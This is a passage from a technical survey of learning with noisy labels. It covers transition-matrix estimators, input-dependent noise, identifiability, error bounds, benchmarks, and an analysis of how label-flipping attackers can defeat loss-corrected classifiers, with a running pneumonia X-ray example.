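The estimate is consistent under those two assumptions and does not require anchor points. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* notes that methods based on neighbours perform poorly near the boundary between classes, where similar inputs can belong to different ones. Errors on similar inputs may also not be independent. If software misreads one blurry X-ray, it will probably misread a similar one, and the matching errors will look like correct labels.

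Confident learning counts the records that a model confidently assigns to a class other than their label. The model must score each record without having trained on it, for instance by cross-validation. The confidence threshold for each class is the average score for that class among the records labelled with it. In the running example, the model gives true positives a positive-class score of 0.7 and true negatives 0.1, so the thresholds are 0.625 for the positive class and 0.75 for the negative class. All 5,000 true positives score above the positive threshold, and 1,500 of them have a negative label, so ρ₊ = 1,500/5,000 = 0.3.

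Class-specific thresholds matter when one flip rate is high. If ρ₊ were 0.6, truly positive records would score only 0.4, but the threshold would fall to 0.34 and the count would still be right. The method is consistent if, with enough data, every record exceeds the threshold of its true class and no other. Inherently ambiguous inputs can violate this condition.

The noise-aware framework trains one network on all records and another only on records whose labels look reliable. It then uses the second network's probabilities as fractional counts, so a record with a 0.9 chance of being a cat adds 0.9 to the cat count. This works if the inputs nearly determine their class. If every clean posterior were 0.1 or 0.9, even a perfect network would give flip rates of 0.41 and 0.21 instead of 0.3 and 0.1, because the fractional count ignores any link between the true and recorded labels of an individual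 record.

With a small trusted set, the analyst can measure T directly. For example, the estimate of ρ₊ is the fraction of true positives that are labeled negative. If experts check 1,000 random records, about 500 are truly positive, and this estimate has a standard error of 0.02. With 200 records, the standard error is 0.046. Patrini and colleagues measured the matrix for Clothing1M this way instead of using their own estimator.

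A simple count is consistent if the choice of records to check does not depend on the recorded label. Suppose experts check 1,000 recorded positives and 1,000 recorded negatives. They find 1,125 true positives, 250 of them with a negative label, so the simple count estimates the share of true positives labelled negative as 0.22 instead of the correct 0.3. Weighting the two groups by their shares in the data, 40% and 60%, gives 0.3. A bank that investigates only its fraud alerts cannot make this correction, because it never sees the fraud that the alerts missed.

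### Selective classification

In September 2026, *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix* replaced the single anchor point with a group of records. For each class, the method trains a classifier on half of the data to separate records with that label from all others. It then ranks the other half by score and, among the top-scoring groups of at least a minimum size, picks the one in which the label is most common. The label frequencies in this group become the row of T. If the group for the positive class contains 1,000 records, all truly positive, and about 700 of them have a positive label, the estimate is about 0.7 with a standard error of 0.014. The classifier only needs to rank the records well, so its probabilities don't need to be well calibrated.

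The paper proves what it describes as the first finite-sample guarantee for estimators of T. With probability at least 1 - δ, every entry in the row is within

C (R + ε) + √(2 ln(k/δ) / m)

of its true value, where m is the number of records in the group and k the number of classes. R is the smallest share of records from other classes that any group of the required size can have, and ε measures how far the chosen group falls short of the best one. C is 2 divided by the gap between the diagonal entry of T and the next largest in its column, which is 2/0.6 = 3.3 in the example. For a group of 1,000 with an R of 2%, an ε of zero and a δ of 5%, the guarantee allows an error of 0.15. The actual bias would be 0.012.

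A smaller minimum size allows a group that can be purer but has more sampling error. If R shrinks in proportion to group size, the error at the best minimum size falls as n^(-1/3), so ten times as much data roughly halves it. If R does not go to zero as the group shrinks, there is no anchor point even in the limit, and a bias remains.

This bound applies to a group chosen without looking at the labels that the method counts. The practical version described above picks the cut-off on the same records, and its bound has a much larger constant. With 5,000 records in the second half, that bound exceeds 1 even if the group contains all of them, so it is uninformative for the running example. A second version trains a series of classifiers with different penalties for leaving a record out of the group. Its bound is close to the simple one, but in one test this version took up to 43 times as long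 to run.

The table gives the average absolute error per entry of T in tests with simulated noise. The last column, added here for comparison, gives the error from assuming there is no noise.

| Data and noise | Anchor points | Cut-off version | Penalty version | No noise assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Handwritten digits, 20% symmetric | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
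| Letters, 20% symmetric | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Satellite images, 20% symmetric | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.067 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% to one class | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Handwritten digits, 45% to one class | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.090 |
| Letters, 45% to one class | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.035 |
| Satellite images, 45% to one class | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.150 |

The new estimators usually do better, but the largest gains come from the letters, where the anchor-point method does worse than assuming no noise. That comparison is probably unfair, because the paper uses the 97th percentile throughout. With 26 letters, each class makes up about 4% of the records, so the percentile falls among the class's weakest examples. With 45% of labels moved to one other class, the cut-off version did worse than the anchor-point method on three of the four data sets. C is 20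 in that setting, compared with about 2.6 for ten classes with 20% symmetric noise.

In a separate test with 5,000 records, the anchor-point method's error grew as the number of features rose from 100 to 1,000, while the errors of the new estimators stayed flat. The paper compares them only with the anchor-point method and an idealised benchmark that starts from the true matrix, so it does not show whether they beat VolMinNet or Dual-T.

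### Does a better matrix give a better classifier?

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests T-Revision and VolMinNet alongside eight other methods. The table gives accuracy in percent on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, with symmetric noise. The best pass is the one with the highest accuracy on clean test labels, so an analyst with only noisy data could not identify it.

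| Method | 20% noise, best pass | 20%, last five passes | 50% noise, best pass | 50%, last five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 94.4 | 84.0 | 93.8 | 52.3 |
| T-Revision | 96.1 | 85.3 | 91.2 | 52.4 |
| VolMinNet | 96.2 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 56.9 |

Both methods helped a little at 20% noise. At 50%, neither reached a higher peak accuracy than uncorrected training, and all three lost more than 30 points by the end of training. Such late declines also occur with the exact matrix, so they are not evidence that the estimates were bad.

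Ma and colleagues also measured the error in VolMinNet's estimate of T at different levels of symmetric noise. A smaller error usually went with higher accuracy, and above 50% noise the error grew sharply while accuracy dropped. They saw a strong link between the quality of the estimate and the quality of the classifier, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because heavier noise makes both T and the classifier harder to learn. A cleaner test would vary the error in T at a fixed noise level, as Patrini and colleagues did by comparing exact and estimated matrices.

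At 90% noise every method collapsed, and the cause was the labels themselves. Under the formula that Ma and colleagues give, an image kept its true label with a probability of 10% and took each of the eight wrong labels with a probability of 11.25%. Each label was therefore less likely to be given to an image of its own class than to an image of any other class, which breaks the condition that anchor points and selective classification both rely on.

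## Noise that depends on the input

The estimators described so far assume that all records of a class have the same flip rates, so they recover one matrix for the whole data set. Under this assumption, an input that is certainly positive is enough to estimate ρ₊ for every positive record. When the rates vary between inputs, that estimate applies only to the input it came from.

### Why the recorded labels cannot determine T(x)

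At each input, the recorded labels determine one number, the noisy posterior q(x). The relation between the posteriors contains three unknowns there: the clean posterior p(x) and the flip rates ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x). Suppose 1,000 blurry X-rays look alike and 400 of them have a positive label, so q is 0.4. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Truly positive | Wrong labels | Best prediction |
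|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous images, flip rates 0.3 and 0.1 | 500 | 200 | Either class |
| All healthy, 40% recorded as positive | 0 | 400 | Negative |
| All ill, 60% recorded as negative | 1,000 | 600 | Positive |

More X-rays of the same kind would measure the 0.4 more precisely but would not show which of the three explanations is right. Requiring the flip rates to sum to less than 1 does not settle it either, since that only requires ρ₊ to be below 0.6 in the second explanation and ρ₋ to be below 0.4 in the third. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) give a general construction in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*. If every row of T(x) equals the noisy posterior, the recorded label has the same distribution whatever the true class, so any clean posterior fits.

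This construction also describes some real annotators. A person or program that sees only the X-ray can respond to the patient's condition only through the image. If such an annotator writes "positive" on 40% of images like these, then ρ₋(x) is 0.4 and ρ₊(x) is 0.6. The two rates sum to 1 at every ambiguous input. A competent annotator's labels can still be useful because they follow the evidence in the image, but conditions on the flip rates at a single input do not capture this.

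### What survives without knowing the rates

Some goals do not require knowing T(x). In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan assume that the two flip rates sum to less than 1 at every input and study which conditions preserve the best classifier or the ranking of the inputs.

If the two flip rates are equal at each input, even if they vary between inputs, the best classifier for recorded labels is also the best for clean ones, because the correct threshold on the noisy posterior is still 0.5, as under symmetric noise. Menon and colleagues also show that if a classifier's error rate on recorded labels exceeds the lowest possible rate by some amount, its error rate on clean labels exceeds the clean optimum by at most 1/(1 - 2m) times that amount, where m is the highest flip rate. At m = 0.4, an excess of 1 percentage point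 on recorded labels means an excess of at most 5 points on clean ones.

Ghosh and colleagues' earlier bound has the same factor but applies to the total clean risk, so it stays above zero even with unlimited data. The newer bound shrinks to zero as training improves, but it holds only if the model is flexible enough to represent the best classifier. The earlier bound holds for any set of candidate classifiers.

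Only the threshold of 0.5 survives in this way. If f(x) is the common flip rate at an input, a clean posterior above t corresponds to a noisy posterior above

t + f(x)(1 - 2t)

Suppose a clinic predicts "positive" whenever the clean posterior exceeds 0.2. To make the same predictions from the noisy posterior, it would need a threshold of 0.23 for sharp X-rays with a flip rate of 0.05 and 0.44 for blurry ones with a rate of 0.4, so no single threshold works for both. For the same reason, balanced accuracy loses the protection it has under class-conditional noise.

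Preserving the ranking takes three conditions, which Menon and colleagues call generalised boundary-consistent noise:

1. The flip rates depend on the input only through a score that puts the inputs in the same order as the clean posterior.
2. Both rates are highest where the clean posterior is near 0.5 and fall, or at least do not rise, towards either end.
3. The difference ρ₊ - ρ₋ never increases as the score rises.

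Under these conditions, q rises whenever p does. The first two conditions describe annotators who make more mistakes on harder cases. The third is less intuitive, but the result fails without it. Suppose annotators never flip a negative, and they miss no positives where p is 0.3 but miss 60% of positives where p is 0.4. The noisy posteriors are then 0.30 and 0.16, which reverses the order.

The second condition excludes some plausible annotators. An annotator who judges only by appearance will miss nearly every patient whose pneumonia does not show in the image, so ρ₊(x) is highest for the healthiest-looking images rather than near the border. The ranking can still be preserved, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

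For data of this kind, Menon and colleagues recommend the Isotron, an algorithm that alternates between fitting a weighted sum of the features and fitting a rising curve from that sum to a probability. It doesn't require knowing the curve or the flip rates in advance. They tested it on handwritten 6s and 7s, discarding the images closest to the border between the digits so that a straight line separated the rest. This made the data fit the theory better than the unfiltered digits would. They then flipped labels more often near the border. With 16% of the labels flipped, the Isotron scored 98.6%, against 98.7% for least-squares regression with a small penalty. With 45% flipped, it scored 80.9% against 68.7%.

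### Assumptions that make T(x) recoverable

A learner who needs T(x) must assume something about it or collect more information. *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) shows that, in general, identifying T(x) takes several noisy labels per input. The proof, which *InstanT* (2023) reproduces, uses a theorem by Kruskal on recovering hidden classes from independent measurements. Three labels per input are enough if T(x) has full rank, which with two classes means that the two flip rates do not sum to 1. Two labels per input are not enough when there are two classes.

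The clustering methods needed triples of labels for the same reason. If 30% of the patients were ill and the rates were 0.14 and 0.20, single labels would be positive, and pairs both positive, as often as under the running rates, but 19.6% of triples would be all positive instead of 17.2%.

However, it cannot separate all three explanations in the table. If all the patients are healthy and each annotator has a 40% chance of writing "positive", then 40% of single labels, 16% of pairs and 6.4% of triples are all positive. The percentages are the same if all the patients are ill and each annotator has a 60% chance of missing the illness. The method can recover both rates only where both classes occur. Like the clustering methods, it also requires errors to be independent given the true class, which is doubtful when several people read the same blurry image. And because an image with three labels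 gives only one triple, not a percentage, the analyst has to pool images that are likely to share a matrix.

Other methods keep one label per record and restrict how T(x) can vary. The simplest restriction is an upper limit on the flip rates, one of the assumptions listed in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021). Limiting both rates to 0.3 rules out the second and third explanations, but a noisy posterior of 0.4 is still consistent with any clean posterior between 0.14 and 0.57. A noisy posterior above 0.65 or below 0.35 determines the best prediction, even though the limit does not identify T(x). The limit is plausible for careful annotators, but recorded labels alone cannot confirm it.

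*Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) treats an image as a mixture of parts, each with its own matrix, and T(x) as the same mixture of those matrices. If an X-ray is 70% clear lung and 30% lung hidden behind the heart, and radiologists miss pneumonia at rates of 0.1 and 0.5 in those parts, respectively, then ρ₊(x) is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. At an anchor point, the noisy posterior gives one row of T(x), so the learner can solve for the parts' matrices using several anchor points with different mixtures. The method therefore needs at least as many anchor points per class as there are parts, while a fixed matrix needs one. It also assumes that the parts that describe the images well are the ones that cause the errors, which is reasonable when part of the lung is hidden but less so when the radiologist is tired.

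Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume instead that similar inputs have similar transition matrices, and they report better results than earlier methods on four synthetic and two real data sets. The assumption is plausible but weak by itself. It cannot rule out the construction where every row of T(x) equals the noisy posterior q, because T(x) then varies as smoothly as q does.

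The structural causal model assumes that the true class and a hidden factor together generate the input, as a disease and a patient's posture generate an X-ray. The distribution of the inputs then carries information about the classes even without labels. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) splits each input into a part that determines the true class and a part that makes labeling errors more likely, and proves that a causal version of T(x) is identifiable if the learner can recover the second part. Recovering that part is the hard step, and the method treats the labels of seemingly reliable examples as clean in the process.

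### A few modes of error

Labels that come from another model need a different assumption, because such a model tends to repeat its mistakes on similar inputs. *MIND* (Ren, 2026) assumes a small number K of error modes, such as blurred object edges or thin structures, each with its own matrix. Within a mode, the errors depend only on the true class. T(x) is then an average of the K matrices, weighted by the probability that x belongs to each mode. With 20 classes and 8 modes, the learner has to estimate the weights and 3,200 matrix entries, and the number of entries doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

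Ren's identifiability theorem assumes that each mode has some inputs that belong to it alone, and that the mode's matrix has full rank and its largest entries on the diagonal. Noise among those inputs is class-conditional, and Ren argues that the diagonal condition then makes the matrix recoverable. This seems too strong, because flip rates of zero also meet both matrix conditions and can fit the same recorded labels. Something like irreducibility must therefore also hold inside each mode.

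The practical version divides the network's internal features into K equal blocks and adds a penalty that pushes the blocks to represent different things. The strength of each block's response sets the weights. To estimate a mode's matrix, the method counts how often each recorded label occurs with each class the network predicts, so if the network has memorised its labels, the estimate would show almost no noise. In Ren's theory, the error also shrinks as K^(-1/D), where D is the number of dimensions along which the errors vary. With five dimensions, halving this error takes 32 times as many modes.

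Ren tests the method mainly on 3D room scans labelled by three existing models, with about 20%, 35% and 40% of the labels wrong, and reports large gains over other methods. The idea of a few modes suits such labels well. It is harder to check whether the network's blocks match the actual modes, because the geometry that helps to recognise a chair may not be what confuses the annotating model.

A small clean set can replace most of these assumptions. Zhu, Zhang and Ren estimate ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x) from records that have both a noisy label and an expert-checked one, and estimate q(x) from the large noisy set. They then adjust the threshold on q for each input. Because a small clean set gives only rough flip rates, they relabel only the records whose q is clearly above or below the threshold. For the rest, they either send the most informative records to experts or draw provisional labels at random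 during the final training. In the X-ray example, checking 50 of the 1,000 blurry images would be enough to tell the three explanations apart, since about 25, 0 and 50 of those patients, respectively, would be ill.

### Relative signal strength

If nobody can supply such information, the question becomes how well any method can do. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues answer it with a quantity that depends only on the two posteriors. For two classes, the *relative signal strength* of an input is

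(q(x) - 0.5) / (p(x) - 0.5)

or 0 if this ratio is negative. It measures how clearly the recorded labels favour the right class, compared with how clearly clean labels would. With more classes, the method compares the leading class with each of the others, in the noisy and in the clean posterior, and takes the smallest ratio of the gaps. If an input certainly belongs to the second of three classes and its noisy posterior is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the signal strength is (0.6 - 0.3)/(1 - 0) = 0.3.

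With the running rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the values are as follows.

| Clean posterior | Noisy posterior | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 1.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The signal is zero for clean posteriors between 0.5 and 0.667, exactly where an uncorrected classifier predicts the wrong class.

Now consider all problems with K classes in which at most a share ε of the inputs has a signal strength of κ or less. *Ignorance Is Bliss* proves that for any learning method, some problem in this set leads to an average excess error of at least

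(K - 1)/K × ε + (a constant / κ) × √(1/n)

where n is the number of records. To get the first term, the proof gives a share ε of the inputs the same recorded label every time, while their true class could be any of the K. Those labels carry no information, so no method can do better than guess, and a guess is wrong with probability (K - 1)/K. The second term is the ordinary cost of a limited sample, which grows as the signal weakens.

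Plain training that ignores the noise comes close to this limit. Its excess error is at most ε plus a term of order (1/κ)√(V/n), up to logarithms, where V measures the flexibility of the candidate classifiers. With ten classes, the term that does not shrink as n grows is 0.9ε in the lower bound and ε in the upper bound. With two classes, these terms differ by a factor of two. The upper bound assumes that the best classifier for the noisy labels is among the candidates and that training finds the candidate that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels. Finding that candidate means minimizing the 0-1 loss, which is rarely feasible.

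### What the bounds mean for loss correction

These results do not make correction pointless, and an example shows what they do rule out. Suppose 20% of all inputs have a noisy posterior of 0.46. For the other 80%, the input determines the class, and the flip rates are 0.3 and 0.1. Plain training predicts "negative" for the 20%, since 0.46 is below 0.5. Correcting for rates of 0.3 and 0.1 lowers the cut to 0.4, so the prediction becomes "positive". The table gives the excess error over the whole population, in percentage points.

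| Truth about the 20% | Plain training | Correction | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negative, 46% recorded as positive | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 60% positive, flip rates 0.3 and 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| All positive, 54% recorded as negative | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Plain training assumes that most recorded labels are right at each input, and correction assumes particular flip rates. Each does as badly as the other when its own assumption fails. The coin toss reaches the lower bound of half of 20%, but nobody who knew anything about the annotators would choose it. The theorem therefore means that correction cannot guarantee an improvement over plain training without further assumptions about T(x). If the noise is class-conditional and the rates are known, the second row is the only possibility, and correction does better than plain training.

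The size of ε also depends on the data. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove that if every input determines its class, the noisy labels lead to the right classifier if and only if the largest entry in each row of every T(x) is on the diagonal. The rates can vary between inputs, and with ten classes almost 90% of the labels can be wrong. If inputs may be ambiguous in any way, the best classifier is guaranteed to stay the same under noise only when all the wrong classes are equally likely at each input. With two classes, this is the condition of equal flip rates that Menon and colleagues found, which the newer proof shows is also necessary.

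Their simulation on handwritten digits is consistent with this. Under symmetric noise, a small network trained on the noisy labels reached 91% accuracy when 80% of the labels were wrong, 85% accuracy when 85% were wrong, and 9% accuracy when 90% were wrong.

### Human-labelled images

To apply the theory, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on features from a network pretrained without the noisy labels. They used CIFAR-N, the CIFAR images with labels from human annotators. Each CIFAR-10 image has three labels. The "aggregate" version takes the majority vote, and the "worst" version uses a wrong label whenever there is one, which makes 40% of its labels wrong. ProMix, like DivideMix, selects samples. Accuracy is in percent.

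| Method | CIFAR-10N, aggregate | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 97.65 | 96.34 | 73.79 |
| DivideMix | 95.01 | 92.56 | 71.13 |
| Plain linear classifier, DINOv2 features | 98.69 | 95.71 | 83.17 |
| Plain linear classifier, network pretrained on unlabelled CIFAR images | 91.78 | 87.84 | 57.95 |

DINOv2 is a large image model that learns from unlabelled pictures. Training on its features while ignoring the noise beat every method on the benchmark's leaderboard, except ProMix on the worst labels. The same approach with features learned from CIFAR alone did worse than DivideMix in every comparison, so good features from outside data probably account for most of the lead. Training the whole network afterwards on the noisy labels undid much of the benefit, and with a smaller DINOv2 model it reduced accuracy on the worst labels from 91.1% to 67.4%.

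The same researchers compared linear classifiers trained on clean and on noisy labels, and estimated that the best predictions of the clean and noisy labels differ on at most 4% of images, although 40% of the worst labels are wrong. This estimate fits the linear classifier's loss of 3.5 points of accuracy relative to clean labels, and it suggests that any correction could gain little. But they did not test loss correction on these features. Of the alternatives they tested, the sigmoid loss raised accuracy on the worst labels to 96.7% and lowered it on CIFAR-100N to 82.0%.

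They also flipped CIFAR-10 labels with the recipe from *Part-dependent Label Noise*. At a 40% noise rate, the plain linear classifier scored 93.4% and the part-based method scored 58.6%. The gap is weak evidence about estimating T(x), because the two methods started from different features.

### Benchmarks with a known cause of error

Most benchmarks of instance-dependent noise use flip probabilities from a formula or labels from imperfect classifiers, and neither method shows why a particular label is wrong. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) instead apply one kind of damage to the input, such as blur, fog or missing values in a table, at one of three severities. A varied pool of classifiers then labels the damaged input, and their average predicted probabilities become its label distribution. For example, speckles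 that close the open top of a handwritten 4 turn it into a plausible 9. An optional filter keeps only records that every classifier labelled correctly before the damage, so any later disagreement must come from the damage.

The benchmark has 90 settings built from CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and census records. Some of the CIFAR-10 settings gave label distributions closer to human uncertainty than an existing synthetic benchmark did. DivideMix and Co-Teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss examples for each other, failed in some settings even though they had coped with a similar amount of noise from unreliable labellers. This is good evidence that a method's score at 40% noise may not carry over to errors from another source at the same rate. The labellers are classifiers that see only the damaged input, so the benchmark does not cover errors from outside the image, such as a mistyped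 health record.

### Rare groups

Input-dependent noise also harms some inputs more than others. In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, Liu analyses a model that memorises labels, meaning that it predicts each class for an input as often as that class occurs among the input's labels. A group of near-identical images counts as one input that appears several times. Wrong labels on frequent inputs reduce overall accuracy more than wrong labels on rare ones. However, Liu proves that loss correction very probably improves on memorisation for frequent inputs, while for rare ones it has a substantial chance of increasing the error.

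The table uses the noise rates from the running example. It gives the average error, in percent, of a model that fits the backward-corrected loss exactly at each input and predicts "positive" with the resulting probability.

| Appearances | Truly negative, memorised | Truly negative, corrected | Truly positive, memorised | Truly positive, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 30 | 23 |
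| 10 | 10 | 6 | 30 | 9 |

When each input appears twice, the correction improves predictions for positives but worsens them for negatives. If a truly negative input has one label of each kind, the corrected model predicts "positive" two times in three, while a model that memorises the labels does so one time in two. When each input appears ten times, the correction helps both classes.

Liu adds that rare inputs may also have higher flip rates, because they are harder to recognise. A single matrix would not show this. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 true positives are X-rays of children, and annotators miss 70% of these but only 28% of the others. The overall rate is still about 0.3, so an estimate of 0.3 would be correct on average. But the children who are certainly ill have a noisy posterior of 0.3, below the corrected cut of 0.4, so the corrected classifier would call them all healthy.

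## What an attacker can do to a learner that assumes structured noise

In the last example, annotators misread children's X-rays more often than other X-rays, and a classifier corrected with a single matrix classified the ill children as healthy. An attacker can cause the same failure on purpose. Loss correction assumes that labels within each class are flipped at random and that the analyst knows the flip rates. An attacker who violates neither assumption does little harm, and published theorems cover most of that case. The calculations for attackers who violate one of them are derived here from the posterior relation and the corrected losses, except where a source is named.

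### Flips at random within each class

An attacker who flips 1,500 randomly chosen positives and 500 randomly chosen negatives produces ordinary class-conditional noise at rates of 0.3 and 0.1. The corrected losses still work, but as usual they need about four times as many records.

Diochnos covers an adversary with more freedom, the one in malicious classification noise, who decides which of the labels open to tampering to flip. A theorem of Sloan, which he reproves, states that the learner needs no more data than under random noise at the same rate. If the learner chooses among H candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule with the fewest disagreements, its error stays below ε with probability at least 1 - δ as long as the number of records is at least

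2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε² (1 - 2η)²)

where η is a known upper bound on the noise rate. With 1,000 candidate rules, an ε of 10% and a δ of 5%, this is about 5,900 records at η = 0.2, compared with 2,100 at a rate near zero.

The proof starts from random noise, in which every label open to tampering has been flipped. With enough records, the correct rule then has fewer disagreements than any rule with an error of ε or more. The adversary may then undo some of the flips. Each undone flip removes a disagreement from the correct rule and either removes one from a bad rule or adds one, so the correct rule's lead stays the same or grows by two. Diochnos remarks that the name "malicious" is a little paradoxical, because a sample with malicious noise generally contains fewer wrong labels than one with random noise.

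The theorem assumes that every input determines its class. When inputs are ambiguous, the adversary can gain by choosing which flips to make. Suppose the adversary can flip the labels of a random 30% of positives and 10% of negatives, and the learner corrects for exactly these rates by thresholding the noisy posterior at 0.4. If the adversary makes every possible flip, this threshold corresponds to a clean posterior of 0.5, the correct value. If the adversary flips only positives, the noisy posterior is 0.7p, where p is the clean posterior, and the threshold corresponds to p = 0.57. If it flips only negatives, the threshold corresponds to p = 0.33. The adversary can therefore change the prediction only for inputs with a clean posterior between 0.33 and 0.57.

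### Flips gathered in one group

An attacker who can choose which records to flip does not face this limit. Suppose that 250 of the 5,000 true positives are X-rays from a portable machine, that these X-rays look different from the rest, and that every patient X-rayed on that machine has pneumonia. Chance errors have already given about 75 of them a negative label. The attacker flips another 150, or 1.5% of all the records, so that 225 of the 250 are recorded as negative. The flip rate in the group rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and its noisy posterior is now 0.1.

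Inputs that are certainly negative also have a noisy posterior of 0.1. If the 250 patients were instead healthy and nobody had tampered with the data, chance errors at a rate of 0.1 would record 25 of them as positive, the same number the attacker left. The two cases have the same inputs and the same frequency of recorded labels at every input. A learner that has only these data must therefore produce the same classifier in both, whatever its algorithm and however many records it has, so it cannot classify the group correctly in both.

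Knowing the flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1 does not help, because they are the correct rates for the untouched records in both worlds. Correcting for them makes the mistake worse, lowering the group's estimated chance of pneumonia from 10% to (0.1 - 0.1)/0.6 = 0. A clinic that sends uncertain cases to a second reader would therefore not send cases from this group.

Diochnos calls the general form of this argument the method of induced distributions and uses it to reprove Kearns and Li's limit on malicious noise. In that proof, two rules agree on one input and disagree on another, which makes up a share ε of the population. The adversary keeps inserting the second input with the wrong label until both of its labels are equally common. The recorded data then have the same distribution whichever rule is true. Kearns and Li's adversary can replace whole examples, whereas the attack on the portable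 X-rays changes only labels and defeats a learner that knows T.

A few other sources of information might seem to expose the attack:

- **The class shares.** If the analyst knows that exactly half of the 10,000 patients are ill, the number of recorded positives should be 4,000, give or take 39. It is now 3,850, nearly four standard deviations short. But a general rise in ρ₊ from 0.30 to 0.33 would give the same number, so the shortfall does not point to a group. An attacker who controls all the errors can avoid it by flipping 225 positives in the group and 1,275 of the other 4,750, which keeps the overall rates at exactly 0.3 and 0.1.
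- **The estimated flip rates.** Confident learning would count the group as negatives. It would find 1,425 negative labels among 4,750 apparent positives and 525 positive labels among 5,250 apparent negatives, and report rates of 0.3 and 0.1. Any estimator that is accurate in the second world reports that world's rates.
- **The losses of individual records.** Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, let the wrong labels depend on the data in any way, but limit their claims to "loss-aligned" corruption. This means that a briefly trained model gives a wrong label a higher loss than a correct one in at least 75% of pairs. For a model that has learned the noisy posterior, the attacked data pass this test with about 92%. Yet inside the group the wrong labels have low losses, and the 25 correct ones have the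 highest losses in the data set. A method that discards records with high losses would discard those 25.

Counting how many labels someone must have changed does not help either. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) studies an adversary who sees the clean sample and then corrupts about a fixed share of it. For each candidate rule, its method estimates how many corruptions the adversary must have made if that rule were true, partly from the share of recorded labels that disagree with the rule. For the portable X-rays, a rule that calls the group ill implies 225 wrong labels and a rule that calls it healthy implies 25, so the label count favours the wrong rule. The paper shows that this count is not enough in general and adds a second one based on the distribution of the examples. The second count would probably detect little here, because an attacker who changes only labels leaves the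 inputs as they were.

The attack also requires that the model can tell the group apart from the other positives. If the 250 X-rays looked like the rest, the model would average over all 5,000 positives. The noisy posterior would then be 0.67 instead of 0.70, and no prediction would change.

### The bias of the corrected loss

The same conclusion follows from the corrected loss itself. Let r be the actual flip rate among the true positives in a group. Their average corrected loss is (1 - r)c₊ + r c₋. It equals ℓ₊ when r = ρ₊, because c₊ and c₋ were chosen to make that so. For any other r, it changes by (r - ρ₊)(c₋ - c₊). Since c₋ - c₊ equals (ℓ₋ - ℓ₊)/(1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋), the average is

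ℓ₊ + [(r - ρ₊) / (1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋)] (ℓ₋ - ℓ₊)

The second term is the bias. At r = 0.9 the fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1, so the average loss is ℓ₋, the loss for true negatives. A model that gives the group a probability of 0.8 has an average corrected loss of 0.1 × (-0.470) + 0.9 × 1.840 = 1.609, the same as if the patients were healthy.

Without correction, the average loss is ℓ₊ + r(ℓ₋ - ℓ₊). Each extra flip moves the corrected loss 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as far as the uncorrected one, because the correction also magnifies the attacker's flips. But before any extra flips, the corrected loss is at the clean value, while the uncorrected loss has already moved 30% of the way towards ℓ₋. The table shows both effects for the group of 250, and its last two columns give the probability of pneumonia that a flexible model learns.

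| Flip rate in the group | Extra flips | Fraction in the bias | Uncorrected model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 175 | 1.17 | 0 | 0, with no lowest loss |

In the last row, the fraction exceeds 1, so ℓ₊ has a negative weight and the backward-corrected loss has no lower limit. Forward correction keeps the loss finite, but the model still ends up at 0.

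For a group of true negatives, the bias is (r - ρ₋)/(1 - ρ₊ - ρ₋) times (ℓ₊ - ℓ₋).

### What it costs to turn a group

To change the learner's prediction for a group, the attacker must push the group's noisy posterior across the learner's decision threshold. This threshold is 0.5 without correction and 0.4 with forward correction, backward correction or class weights, so the attacker must flip the same number of labels against all three methods.

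An uncorrected classifier predicts negative for a group of positives once more than half of their labels are wrong, which is 125 labels in a group of 250. Chance errors supply 75 of them, so the attacker needs more than 50 extra flips. In a group of 250 negatives, chance supplies only 25, so the attacker needs more than 100. With the correct T, the prediction for a group of positives becomes wrong when more than 60% of its labels are wrong (150 labels), and for a group of negatives when more than 40% are wrong (100 labels). The attacker then needs more than 75 extra flips in either group.

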